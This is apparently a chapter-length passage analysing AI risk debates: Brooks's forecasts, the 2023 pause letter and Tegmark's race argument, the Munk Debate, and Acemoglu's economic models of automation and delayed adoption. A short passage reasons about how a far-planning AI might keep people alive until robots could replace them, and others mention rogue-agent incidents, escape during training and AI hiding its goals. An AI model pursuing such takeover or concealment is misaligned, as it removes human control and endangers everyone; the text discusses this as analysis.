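Brooks knows this field well, but he also has a stake in it. His company sells warehouse robots on wheels, and he says investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will take over most human jobs in two years. In his January 2026 scorecard he wrote that humanoids had shown no practical work, could not get up after a fall and could not recharge themselves. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, replied that the company's robot Digit could get up after a fall and recharge itself, and had moved more than 140,000 containers for paying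 customers. Brooks published the reply in full and said that Agility was not among the companies he meant. Hurst agreed with Brooks's larger points that people cannot yet safely touch these robots and that humanoids will not enter homes for a decade or more.

### Four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks offered a general explanation of why forecasts go wrong. According to *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, people confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

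1. A research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Language models arrived about sixty years after researchers settled, in 1960, on the kind of model neuron that today's networks still use.
2. Hype can appear in months. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents, and a year later nearly every bus did.
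3. Large-scale deployment takes decades for hardware and typically 20 years or more even for software.
4. Reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years of deployment at scale, as it did with electricity and container shipping.

A reader asked whether the cycles might be getting shorter. Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake and compared it to believing that one is alive at the golden time when Jesus returns. He mocked the question without answering it. Language models might spread faster than earlier software because people can use them in plain English, on phones they already own. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, less than three years after releasing it.

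Brooks's example of slow software adoption is Linux, a free operating system that programmers began developing in 1991. He dates its success to 2012, when Microsoft adopted it. But Microsoft sold the main competing product, so it had a strong reason to adopt Linux late. Brooks is more convincing when he says that businesses are slow to reorganise around new software, since an employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon while the firm's procedures stay the same for years.

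In his July revision, Brooks noted that outside events usually delay new technology, but that a bad enough event, such as a war, can speed it up, as with the V-2. If governments came to see AI as they saw missiles in 1944, the usual time scales would be a poor guide.

### What the record can prove

Brooks's record is good evidence against company promises about cars and robots. Executives gave dates, Brooks said they were much too early, and he was mostly right. Anyone who expects robots to replace most manual workers within five years should have to explain why this promise is more credible than the earlier ones.

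The record is weaker evidence that Brooks can tell *when* things will happen. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. This counts as right, although they made up less than 8.5% in 2025 and he now says he was far too optimistic. Someone who had written "NET 2100" beside every line of the table would so far have made only one clear mistake, about language models, and one arguable mistake, about Waymo. Brooks attached no probabilities to his predictions, so nobody can check whether he was right more often when he was more confident. He also grades his own predictions. He does this more honestly than most pundits and publishes his errors, but the Waymo case shows how much the result can depend on who does the grading.

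Brooks's predictions also have little to do with superintelligence, and none gives a date for it. The closest is about a robot that understands people the way a six-year-old does, which he does not expect before 2050. Even if he is right, a system could be dangerous without that kind of understanding, just as Wiener's missile program could.

Slow deployment also offers little protection against an AI system that acts through computer networks, because software spreads so easily. Brooks seems to have published nothing about the rogue-agent incidents of 2026, and his August essay mentions AI agents only as an example of hype, so his view of the incidents is unknown.

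His evidence about robots matters for one part of the argument about extinction. Computers need electricity, and power stations need people who can climb ladders, find leaks and replace worn parts. If robots cannot do this work for another twenty years, an AI system that killed everyone before then would soon lose its power supply. A system that planned far enough ahead would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until robots could replace them, though one that pursued a narrower goal without planning that far might not.

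## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

In March 2023, Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Tegmark wants people to act while they are still unsure who is right about superintelligence, because they may not get a second try if they lose control of it. Rodney Brooks can wait until 2050 to find out which of his own forecasts come true, since a mistake about driverless taxis does little harm.

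### From a film to a campaign

In spring 2014 the film *Transcendence*, about a scientist whose mind is uploaded to a computer, was in cinemas. Tegmark used the occasion to write an article with Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek, which The Independent ran under Hawking's name as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. The four scientists warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever.

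Part of their case was that a brain is an arrangement of particles, and no physical law stops other arrangements from doing more advanced computations. This is a good argument that superintelligence is possible, which Brooks also accepts in principle, but it doesn't show when superintelligence might arrive.

They complained mainly about complacency. If aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would not simply promise to leave the lights on. Yet they said little serious research on the risks of AI was being done outside nonprofit institutes, of which they named four. One was the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had just founded with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others. The biographical note at the end of the article omits this.

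They also wrote that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on whether anyone can control it. Daron Acemoglu has focused mostly on the first question, and Tegmark on the second.

In 2017 Tegmark published *Life 3.0*, a popular book about the future of AI. He sorted opinions by when people expect machines to surpass humans and whether they think that would be good. "Digital utopians" expect it this century and welcome it, much as Marvin Minsky did. "Techno-skeptics" think building such machines is so difficult that it will take hundreds of years, so they see no point in worrying now. Tegmark put himself in a third group, the "beneficial-AI movement", whose members think such machines could well arrive this century and that a good outcome will take hard work.

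Tegmark named Brooks as a techno-sceptic, along with the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark said the utopians and the sceptics agree on little except that nobody needs to worry.

The label fits what Brooks had said about the next few hundred years, but it leaves out his argument about learning from weaker machines first, which does not depend on dates. Tegmark's scheme also has no obvious place for someone like Acemoglu, who worries most about the companies that own AI. Tegmark had considered that danger, though. His book opens with a story in which a few employees of one company secretly build a superintelligent machine, keep it under control, and use it to take over the world.

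### The terms of the pause

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and became public on 29 March, according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks all AI laboratories to immediately stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It says that the pause should include all the key companies and be verifiable by outsiders, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies cannot arrange this quickly.

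All other AI work could continue, including selling existing systems and making them safer and easier to understand. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Companies would also work with governments on new regulators, tracking of large collections of computer chips, labels for AI-generated material, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption.

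The shared rules would require developers to show that a system was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof that prosecutors must meet in a criminal trial. Nobody knew how to show this for a large neural network in 2023, so a company that took the requirement literally could have waited far longer than six months.

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" or explain how anyone would verify the pause. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute tried to address both problems in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which suggested measuring power by the total computation used to train a model and limiting training runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders would have had to guess where to set the threshold.

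That September, Tegmark told the technology editor Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that governments could find out who is buying and running the chips needed for AI. Only a few companies make the chips, and the data centres that house them use megawatts of power and are visible from space. This is a fair answer to the objection that nobody could enforce a pause, at least while the best models need huge data centres.

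A threshold based on GPT-4's training becomes less effective as engineers learn to do more with less computing. If a future model as capable as GPT-4 needs only a fraction of the chips, it will fall below the threshold. Tegmark himself said in the interview that smaller, more efficient models were "even more scary", and compared them to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase. He pointed out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

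### Six months for whom?

Many critics objected that a pause would let rivals catch up. The institute's staff replied that six months was too short for that, but they also admitted that the safety measures they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The two answers are hard to reconcile, because if companies resume after six months, most of the work will be unfinished, and if they wait until it is finished, their rivals may have time to catch up.

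Some signatories also had something to gain. Fortune (2023) listed Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, among the first 1,100 names. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. This made the objection about rivals easy to believe, though it doesn't prove that he signed in bad faith and has no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea.

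Others thought the letter was advertising for the companies it criticised. The signatories had written of "powerful digital minds", and the first paper in their references was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the harms of large language models. The researchers who wrote that paper replied within days that such language exaggerated what the models could do and distracted readers from the harm companies were already doing. The institute's staff said they might be wrong about AGI, but that criminals could misuse GPT-4 whatever it was called. They also listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power as harms that deserved work. Their reply is good on the harms, but the pause would not have stopped criminals from misusing GPT-4, since the companies would have kept selling it.

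### The race argument

Tegmark's reasons for wanting a pause, from the letter and what he said about it in 2023, fit together like this:

1. Companies are making AI more capable, and nothing in physics stops it from surpassing people at nearly every kind of thinking.
2. Greater capability brings power, so machines that far surpass people could take control from them if the machines' goals conflict with theirs.
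3. Nobody can fully specify the goals people want a machine to have, or check which goals a trained network has actually acquired.
4. A company that stops to solve this problem loses ground to one that doesn't, so no company will wait on its own.
5. Someone outside the race therefore has to make all the companies slow down together.

How fast AI is improving and how well researchers can check its goals are both empirical questions. On the second, the evidence in 2023 favoured Tegmark. Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, who had tested GPT-4 for Microsoft, whether the model had developed goals of its own, and Bubeck said he had no idea. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) recounts this exchange. It also quotes another signatory, Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Barto cited Norbert Wiener's old warning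 about the purpose people put into a machine.

The link between capability and power is partly empirical and partly conceptual. People dominate stronger animals because they are cleverer, but nobody has seen anything cleverer than people, so the comparison can only suggest what would happen. Tegmark sometimes treats the link as true by definition. In his *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023) for the US Senate, he says that superintelligent systems far exceed human abilities and therefore "by definition cannot be understood or effectively controlled". But a definition can't settle whether people could control such systems. Earlier that autumn, he and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had proposed using mathematical proofs to keep even AGI controllable, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*. That proposal makes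 sense only if people can control a system cleverer than they are.

A simple calculation illustrates the claim about competition. Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $100 billion. They split it equally if both train a new model or both wait, but if only one trains, that firm gets everything. Suppose also that if either firm trains, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows what one firm can expect to earn.

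| | The other firm waits | The other firm trains |
|---|---|---|
| This firm waits | $50 billion | nothing |
| This firm trains | $90 billion | $45 billion |

Training pays better whatever the other firm does, so both train and expect $45 billion each, although they would have had $50 billion each if both had waited. This can happen even if neither firm is greedy or stupid. In his interview with Albergotti, Tegmark compared it to everyone driving at full speed towards a cliff because there is a lot of money just beyond the edge, while fog hides where the edge is.

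If both firms think disaster is more likely than not, training while the other waits would bring in less than $50 billion on average. Each firm would therefore rather wait, as long as it could be sure the other was waiting too. They would need inspectors they trusted, but nobody would have to force them to stop. Whether a pause has to be forced on competitors thus depends largely on how dangerous they believe the technology is.

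Tegmark relies on such beliefs when people ask him about China. He told Albergotti that the Chinese Communist Party was terrified of a company building a superintelligence and overthrowing the Party, and that no government would want to go extinct. These fears explain why the Party would restrain private companies. They are weaker evidence that it would hold back a project of its own, unless its leaders share Tegmark's view that nobody could control the result.

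There was evidence of a race in 2023. Struckman and Kupiec quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announcing that "a race starts today", and report that Google created a fast-track review to release AI products sooner. But competition does not rule out every unilateral pause, since some laboratories briefly stopped parts of their training in 2026 after serious incidents. Tegmark's conclusion also depends on an assumption he doesn't always state, that governments would use the power to stop companies better than the companies use their freedom.

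### Who signed at MIT

The institute counts 31,810 signatures, although Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 in mid-2023. Some early signatures were fake, because the letter leaked before the institute was ready and pranksters added other people's names. The staff later said they had checked the names at the top of the list.

Besides Tegmark, the signatories from MIT included Phillip Isola, a professor who works on computer vision and had spent a year at OpenAI; Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student; and Camilo Rojas, a fellow at the Media Lab. Acemoglu's name is also on the published list. There seems to be no full count of MIT signatories, but the list includes people who disagree about the main danger of AI.

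Struckman and Kupiec were MIT students who wanted to know why people had signed the letter. For a course paper in spring 2023, they emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and those who answered may differ from those who didn't. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he thought AI was too important to leave to the free market.

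Isola worried most that countries would turn AI into weapons. He thought the country with the most powerful system would have an advantage, which creates an arms race. He said he would be more comfortable if AI development were limited to research, but admitted it was hard to separate research from business. James Koppel, who had earned his doctorate at MIT, was much closer to Tegmark. He argued that people should not build powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

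Another signatory was Benjamin Kuipers, by then a professor at the University of Michigan, who in his 1976 comments on Weizenbaum's book had held people responsible for whatever machines do. He told the students that the companies were not trying to destroy the world, but that a pause was unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to stop. On this account, the people responsible are easy to identify, but each can cite the others as a reason to continue.

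The signatures are therefore evidence that many experts wanted governments to pay more attention to AI, often for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence. Signing the letter did not necessarily mean agreeing with Tegmark's view of extinction.

Acemoglu's writing that spring suggests the same. In June, he and Simon Johnson argued in the New York Times that Microsoft and Google's lead in AI threatened to bring political and economic oppression, and the two had just published a book setting out their own programme. It is unclear what Johnson thought of the pause. But the signatories had also written that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is consistent with both economists' views.

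Brooks was telling people to calm down. A few days before the letter became public, he published a list of earlier AI techniques that had led people to expect AGI far too soon. The list begins with John McCarthy's belief that the computers of the 1960s were powerful enough for AGI. *Rodney Brooks sounds a cautionary note about GPTs* (2023) reproduces part of it. In May he told IEEE Spectrum, as Futurism reported, that language models are good at producing what an answer should sound like, which is different from what it should be. He seems to have said little about the pause itself, but his argument implies that it was premature.

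He had a point about GPT-4, which could complete only very short software tasks when METR later tested it. But the signatories were asking companies to pause work on its successors. Past disappointments are a reason to doubt warnings about those systems, but they don't help much in judging them, so people should still look for evidence of danger.

### The Munk Debate

At a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had also signed the letter, joined him, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against the motion, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023).

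Tegmark said that people should be humble about a technology they did not understand, and kept asking his opponents how probable they thought a catastrophe was. LeCun and Mitchell gave quite different reasons for voting against the motion. LeCun expected superintelligence eventually, but thought that engineers would make it safe because nobody would be foolish enough to build a dangerous one. His reason depends on people behaving sensibly under competition, which Tegmark denied in his argument about a race. Mitchell doubted that superintelligence was anywhere near, and thought that speculating about it took attention away from present harms.

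Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, while opposition rose from 33% to 36%. The side that gains votes wins, so Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point win for LeCun and Mitchell, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

A swing this small means very little. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers had to collect the second vote by email, as commenters noted under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Even if 1,000 people had replied, chance could have moved the result by two or three points, and those who replied may not have been typical of the audience. The figures also do not support the announcement by Munk Debates (2023) that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The swing would have looked the same if a fifth of the audience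 had switched to one side and nearly as many to the other.

The motion was also vague about probability, so a person who thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction could reasonably vote either way. Bengio corrected a similar confusion in the same comments. A summary of the debate had presented his figure of 10% to 50% as the risk of an existential catastrophe, but it was an estimate of the chance of superhuman AI, based on a show of hands by researchers at a workshop.

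### From a pause to a licence

In October 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer invited Tegmark to a Senate forum on AI and innovation. In his statement, Tegmark divided AI into narrow systems built for one task, controllable general-purpose systems, and uncontrollable superintelligence. He argued that the first two could provide nearly all the benefits people had so far imagined, so nobody needed to build superintelligence to get them. He attributed this claim to unnamed experts, and it is hard to see how anyone could know whether it is true.

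He made five recommendations:

- Developers of powerful general-purpose systems, and of narrow systems for dangerous uses such as running critical infrastructure, should need independent audits and a licence before release.
- The government should set cybersecurity standards and make companies register large purchases of computing hardware and large training runs.
- A single federal agency should oversee general-purpose AI.
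- Developers of the most advanced systems should be liable for the harm they cause.
- The government should spend more on safety research.

Most importantly, his licensing plan would require developers to prove that their systems were suitable for release, and nobody would get a licence even to develop uncontrollable AI until adequate protections existed. He no longer asked for a fixed number of months, which answers the complaint that six was arbitrary. However, the new restrictions could last forever if nobody finds the required proof.

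Tegmark told the senators that regulation would protect innovation. He cited the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over thirty years, and argued that better oversight could have prevented both the accident and the public backlash. But nuclear plants already needed federal licences in 1979, and American utilities had been cancelling orders for years because of rising costs. His example supports careful inspection more than licensing.

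### What the letter achieved

No laboratory paused. The Decoder reported that by the autumn Google was preparing its Gemini models and OpenAI was adding features to GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told an audience at MIT in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI could have kept to much of the proposed pause without changing its plans, which suggests that six months was too short to test whether any laboratory was willing to stop.

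Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI companies should slow down, because people had been afraid of being called scaremongers. He was overwhelmed by how well the letter had done this, and he pointed to Senate hearings and a poll in which two thirds of Americans favoured some kind of pause.

People talked about the risks much more in 2023 than before, but it is hard to say how much the letter contributed. ChatGPT had come out only four months before the letter. In May the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a separate statement about the risk of extinction, which would have made headlines anyway. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the pause letter, thought it had made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious, but he told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody could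 know whether they would have gone faster without it.

Tegmark also expected events to move quickly. In September 2023 he cited a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that AGI would arrive in 2026, with superintelligence within a year of it, though he said he did not know the date. In July 2026 the site's forecasters gave August 2028 for even a weak form of AGI. The delay of about two years counts against treating the earlier date as firm, but it would not reassure anyone who thinks the world needs decades to prepare. In 2025 the institute dropped the time limit and called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

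## The economists' argument about power and the direction of technology

Daron Acemoglu signed the 2023 letter that called for a pause, but a pause would only change how fast companies build AI. He and Simon Johnson care more about which kind of AI companies build and who gains from it. Much of their argument rests on a model of automation that Acemoglu developed with the economist Pascual Restrepo. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) explains that model for a wider audience.

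### Tasks and so-so automation

Economists used to assume that most new technology makes workers more productive and therefore raises wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead divided production into tasks, such as cutting cloth, sewing it, packing the shirts and keeping the accounts. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

When machines take over a task, people do a smaller share of the work, so a smaller share of income goes to wages (the displacement effect). But production also becomes cheaper, so customers can buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines still can't do (the productivity effect). Wages rise or fall depending on which effect is larger.

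Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, spends the same amount on each, and produces 1,000 units of output a year. People do 80 of the tasks, so they earn 800. Machines then take over four more tasks at three quarters of the old cost. That saves about 1% of all spending (a quarter of 4%), so output rises by about 1%, to 1,010. Workers now do 76 tasks and get 76% of output, or about 768, which is 4% less than before. Output would have had to reach about 1,053 for them to still earn 800.

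Acemoglu and Restrepo call this so-so automation. Their examples include automated telephone menus and self-checkout tills, which replace cashiers without making shops much more efficient. A highly productive machine can therefore be better for wages than one that is only just worth buying.

Workers also gain when firms create new tasks for them. Machines replaced most farm labourers, but people found work as engineers, clerks and mechanics, jobs that had barely existed before. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly made up for displacement in the United States for four decades after the Second World War, but then fell behind. David Autor has since collected much more detailed evidence on new work.

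The loss in the example need not be permanent. In the simplest version of the model, if firms can keep buying machines at the same price, they invest until wages are higher than before, because labour is the only thing still scarce. This assumes that all workers are interchangeable, so the higher wages would be little help to a 55-year-old cashier who cannot become a mechanic.

### Who chooses the technology

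In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson applied this thinking to a thousand years of history. They argued that new technology makes most people better off only if they have enough power to influence which technology gets built or to claim a share of the proceeds. One of their cases is medieval farming, where better ploughs and mills did little for the peasants who made up most of the population.

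England had about 6,000 watermills in 1086. A watermill could save a household many hours of grinding grain by hand, but lords owned most of the mills. They could make their tenants use them and keep part of the grain as payment. According to a monk's chronicle, a churchman named Herbert built his own windmill near Bury St Edmunds in about 1191. Herbert said that nobody should be denied the wind, and that he would grind only his own grain. Abbot Samson was furious. He said the townspeople would take their grain to Herbert, and that the abbot could not lawfully punish them because they were free men. Herbert pulled the mill down before the abbot's servants could.

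The windmill worked as well for Herbert as it would have for the abbot. It would probably have made flour cheaper by adding competition, but the abbot had the power to prevent that.

But economic historians have another explanation for why peasants stayed poor. England's population at least doubled between 1086 and 1300, so the extra food fed more people instead of making each person richer. After the Black Death killed a third or more of the population in 1348 and 1349, wages rose, although lords still owned the mills and Parliament passed a law to keep wages down. The scarcity of workers gave them bargaining power, which fits Acemoglu and Johnson's argument, but it also suggests that a different choice of technology would have helped peasants less than their book implies.

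The blog post *I can't help it, the road just rolls out behind me* quotes a broader objection that The Economist made in August 2026. The magazine complained that Acemoglu and Johnson play down a more compelling claim, that technological progress has made the average person many times richer than people were before industry. They do not deny this, but they argue that the gains reached ordinary people only after political struggle, and too late to help a weaver who lost his living in 1810.

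The recoveries after the plague and in the twentieth century both happened while employers still needed workers. If AI could do nearly all work, a strike would no longer threaten anyone, and people might have no way to win back what they had lost. Acemoglu and Johnson usually write about harms that a society can reverse, but this argument leads to a possible existential risk that does not depend on AI disobeying people.

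### Pro-worker AI

In 2023, Acemoglu, Johnson and Autor proposed a remedy, which was to develop AI that gives people new tasks or makes them better at the ones they have. Acemoglu gave elDiarioAR the example of a program that shows a teacher what her pupils find hardest and when to split them into smaller groups. A school that used it this way would need more teachers.

Their first proposal, according to Mint's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's views on AI need to be debated*, was to tax labour and machines more equally. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and a machine that does the same job costs $55,000. If taxes add 25% to the cost of the worker and 5% to the cost of the machine, the firm would pay $62,500 for the worker or $57,750 for the machine. It buys the machine, even though the worker costs less before tax. Equal tax rates would end this kind of automation without anyone having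 to decide which inventions are good for workers.

The three economists also wanted limits on the surveillance of employees, public money for research on tools that complement people, and a centre of AI expertise inside the federal government. These proposals require more judgement. The teacher's program might also let a school hire a cheaper, less qualified adult to teach the class, and its inventor could not know in advance how schools would use it.

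Acemoglu has since gone further on taxes. He wants to tax capital more and labour less, supports strong public insurance and is open to a wealth tax, according to Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen*. His new book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026), calls for a "working-class liberalism" that puts good jobs, public services and local communities first. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends him from the left but calls his proposals "all too vague".

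None of these policies would stop a company from building a superintelligence. They might slow the company down a little by making it less profitable to replace people.

### The distraction argument

In July 2021 Acemoglu wrote in the Washington Post that people should be afraid of AI, "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He said that nearly all progress had been in narrow tasks and that AI did nothing close to true reasoning, but that it was already eliminating jobs, distorting public debate and helping China to watch the Uyghurs. He told readers to recognise these harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

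Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a popular blog, replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021). He accused Acemoglu of arguing that because AI is dangerous now, it cannot be dangerous later. He compared this to saying that climate change already causes wildfires, so nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100.

Alexander was right that present harm is no evidence against later harm. But Acemoglu was advising people what to worry about, and his advice could be good if people have limited attention and superintelligence is very unlikely. Acemoglu also gave a short argument against fearing superintelligence, although Alexander said the article contained none. He argued that AI could do only narrow tasks and could not reason. This was a fair description of most systems in 2021, but general-purpose language models have made it out of date.

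Alexander did not accept that people had to choose between worrying about present harms and worrying about superintelligence. In 2017 Max Tegmark's institute had held a conference at Asilomar in California, where researchers from both camps agreed on shared goals. He added that research into how a parole program makes its decisions could later help reveal whether a much more capable system was hiding its goals. The parole example is a good one, but not every remedy works for both problems. Taxing workers and machines equally, for instance, would not make the machines easier to control. Researchers have since run experiments on whether warnings about extinction reduce concern about other harms.

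Alexander also criticised Acemoglu's evidence. Acemoglu had written that firms which increase their use of AI by 1% cut hiring by about 1%. The paper he cited, which he had co-written, found that workplaces exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for non-AI jobs, but it found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Alexander pointed out that this was weak support for someone who wanted people to ignore speculative dangers in favour of visible ones.

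Five years later, much of the harm to workers that Acemoglu fears has not happened yet. In September 2026 he told elDiarioAR that American job losses had been small so far, and that programming was the only occupation with significant cuts, followed by legal advice and customer service. Yet Watson reported that he told CBS unemployment could triple within ten years if governments do nothing. He may well be right, but like Tegmark, he is asking people to act on a forecast before the damage shows up in the statistics.

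By then he also no longer ruled out extinction. He seems to have given the newspaper odds for a killer robot within ten years, but the printed sentence has an extra negative, so his meaning is unclear. He still worries more about democracies losing control to the companies that build AI than about AI turning into HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Acemoglu sees job losses and the loss of democracy as parts of the same danger. In Fortune (2026), he asked what would happen to democracy if 30% or 40% of new graduates could not find work.

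The loss of control he describes can also make the one Tegmark describes more likely, because a company that answers to nobody can skip safety tests. Outside inspection would help with both. But an elected government could own the laboratory, share the profits fairly and still build a system it could not switch off.

### When it pays to go slowly

Acemoglu comes closest to arguing for a pause in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), written with Todd Lensman, who was also in MIT's economics department. The article cites the 2023 letter on its first page and shows mathematically that it could make sense to delay a very productive technology.

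In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, such as disinformation, cyberattacks or mass unemployment. If a disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely, so people learn something by waiting.

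A planner acting for the whole society should switch a sector to the new technology only when

yearly gain > chance that a disaster is coming × yearly rate at which it would arrive × chance of getting stuck × total future loss if stuck

The authors chose illustrative numbers. The chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If it is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year, which means it takes 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have switched would get stuck. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 4% a year. The damage in a stuck sector is one to five times what the sector produces.

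One example is a sector where it is three times output, after 20 years have passed safely. If the sector produces 100 a year with the old technology, it could produce 113 with a new one that improves by 2.6% a year, a gain of 13. The chance that a disaster is still coming has fallen to 8.4%. If the sector got stuck, its total loss in today's terms would be about 21,100. Multiplying that by 8.4%, 5% and 50% gives an expected loss of 44 a year, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait. The table repeats the calculation after 40 years, and for a new technology that improves by 3.8% a year.

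| Safe years so far | Chance a disaster is still coming | Gain and expected loss, 2.6% growth | Gain and expected loss, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 13 and 44 | 43 and 312 |
| 40 | 3.3% | 27 and 19 | 105 and 172 |

After 40 years the sector should adopt the slower technology but not the faster one, even though the faster one would double the sector's output. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and a sector stuck with it suffers that growing damage forever. Acemoglu and Lensman found that the whole economy should take about 40 years to adopt the slower technology and almost 60 to adopt the faster one.

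The surprising part of this result depends on the faster technology growing at almost the same rate as the planner discounts the future, which makes distant losses count heavily. If she discounts at 5% instead of 4%, the sector in the table should adopt the faster technology before the slower one. The authors also showed that where the damage is smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. They warned that nobody knows the true values. The case for some delay is less sensitive to these values, because it requires only a serious risk, some chance of being stuck with the technology and something to learn by waiting.

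In this model, private firms adopt AI too early because they pay for only part of the damage it does. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI that floods an election with lies, so it would adopt early where society should wait longest. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about each one. A single tax on all AI would slow everyone down without changing the order. The paper's simpler alternative is to temporarily ban AI in the sectors where it could do the most harm and let the others use it.

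On one important point, this supports people who want a pause. A society can rationally delay something enormously valuable even if it isn't especially afraid of risk. But Acemoglu and Lensman were writing about using AI, while the 2023 letter was about training it. In their model, the new technology improves at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. Waiting to adopt a system would not protect anyone from a model that escaped during training. The disaster in their model also leaves the economy running and lets half the affected sectors recover, whereas extinction would allow no recovery.

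The authors also assumed that people learn about the dangers at the same rate however little they use the technology. If people can find the dangers only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting. Joshua Gans disagrees with Acemoglu mainly on this point, because Gans wants people to experiment and deal with problems as they appear. Gans (2024) also suggested making AI adoption more reversible, for example through changes to institutions and infrastructure. A hospital could keep enough staff who know how to work without the software. In the model, halving the chance of being unable to reverse adoption reduces the expected loss as much as halving the chance of disaster, and it is probably easier.

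### If people stop learning

Acemoglu has since described a harm that could come from AI working well. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who need both general knowledge shared by the community and knowledge of their own circumstances to make good decisions. When they make an effort to learn about their own circumstances, they also add a little to the shared knowledge.

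When a farmer spends a week finding out why her beans are dying, her neighbours also learn something about the local soil. If an AI agent tells her what to do about them, she saves a week but her neighbours learn nothing. It is still sensible for each farmer to take the advice, because she was never making the effort for her neighbours' benefit.

If the AI's advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own efforts, general knowledge in the model eventually disappears, even though everyone still gets excellent personal advice. More accurate AI helps people up to a point and then makes them worse off. The paper suggests that regulators might therefore want to limit how precise the advice is. Better ways of pooling what people know are always beneficial in the model, and they sound much easier to defend than less precise advice to a farmer whose beans are dying.

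Like Joseph Weizenbaum's "world without values", this would be a lasting loss that required neither superintelligence nor a war. It is a theoretical possibility that depends heavily on the model's assumptions, including that shared knowledge comes from human effort. If AI systems also made discoveries that people could check and publish, the stock of knowledge could keep growing while individuals learned less. People would then depend on machines for new knowledge, which is a different problem.

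### Who should decide

The model of adoption has a planner who chooses for everyone. In the posts that Gans collected in October 2026, Acemoglu gave this role to democratic institutions. He has also asked what it means to align AI with human objectives: "Which humans? Whose objectives?" He pointed out that the leaders of AI companies want different things from American workers or people in poor countries.

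Gans agreed with part of this. He wrote that somebody always chooses what a machine-learning system is trained to achieve, and that the people who rate its answers put their own judgements into it. He mentioned the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic had written a "constitution" for its AI without holding a public convention. These are good reasons to want more people involved, even if every system does exactly what its makers intend.

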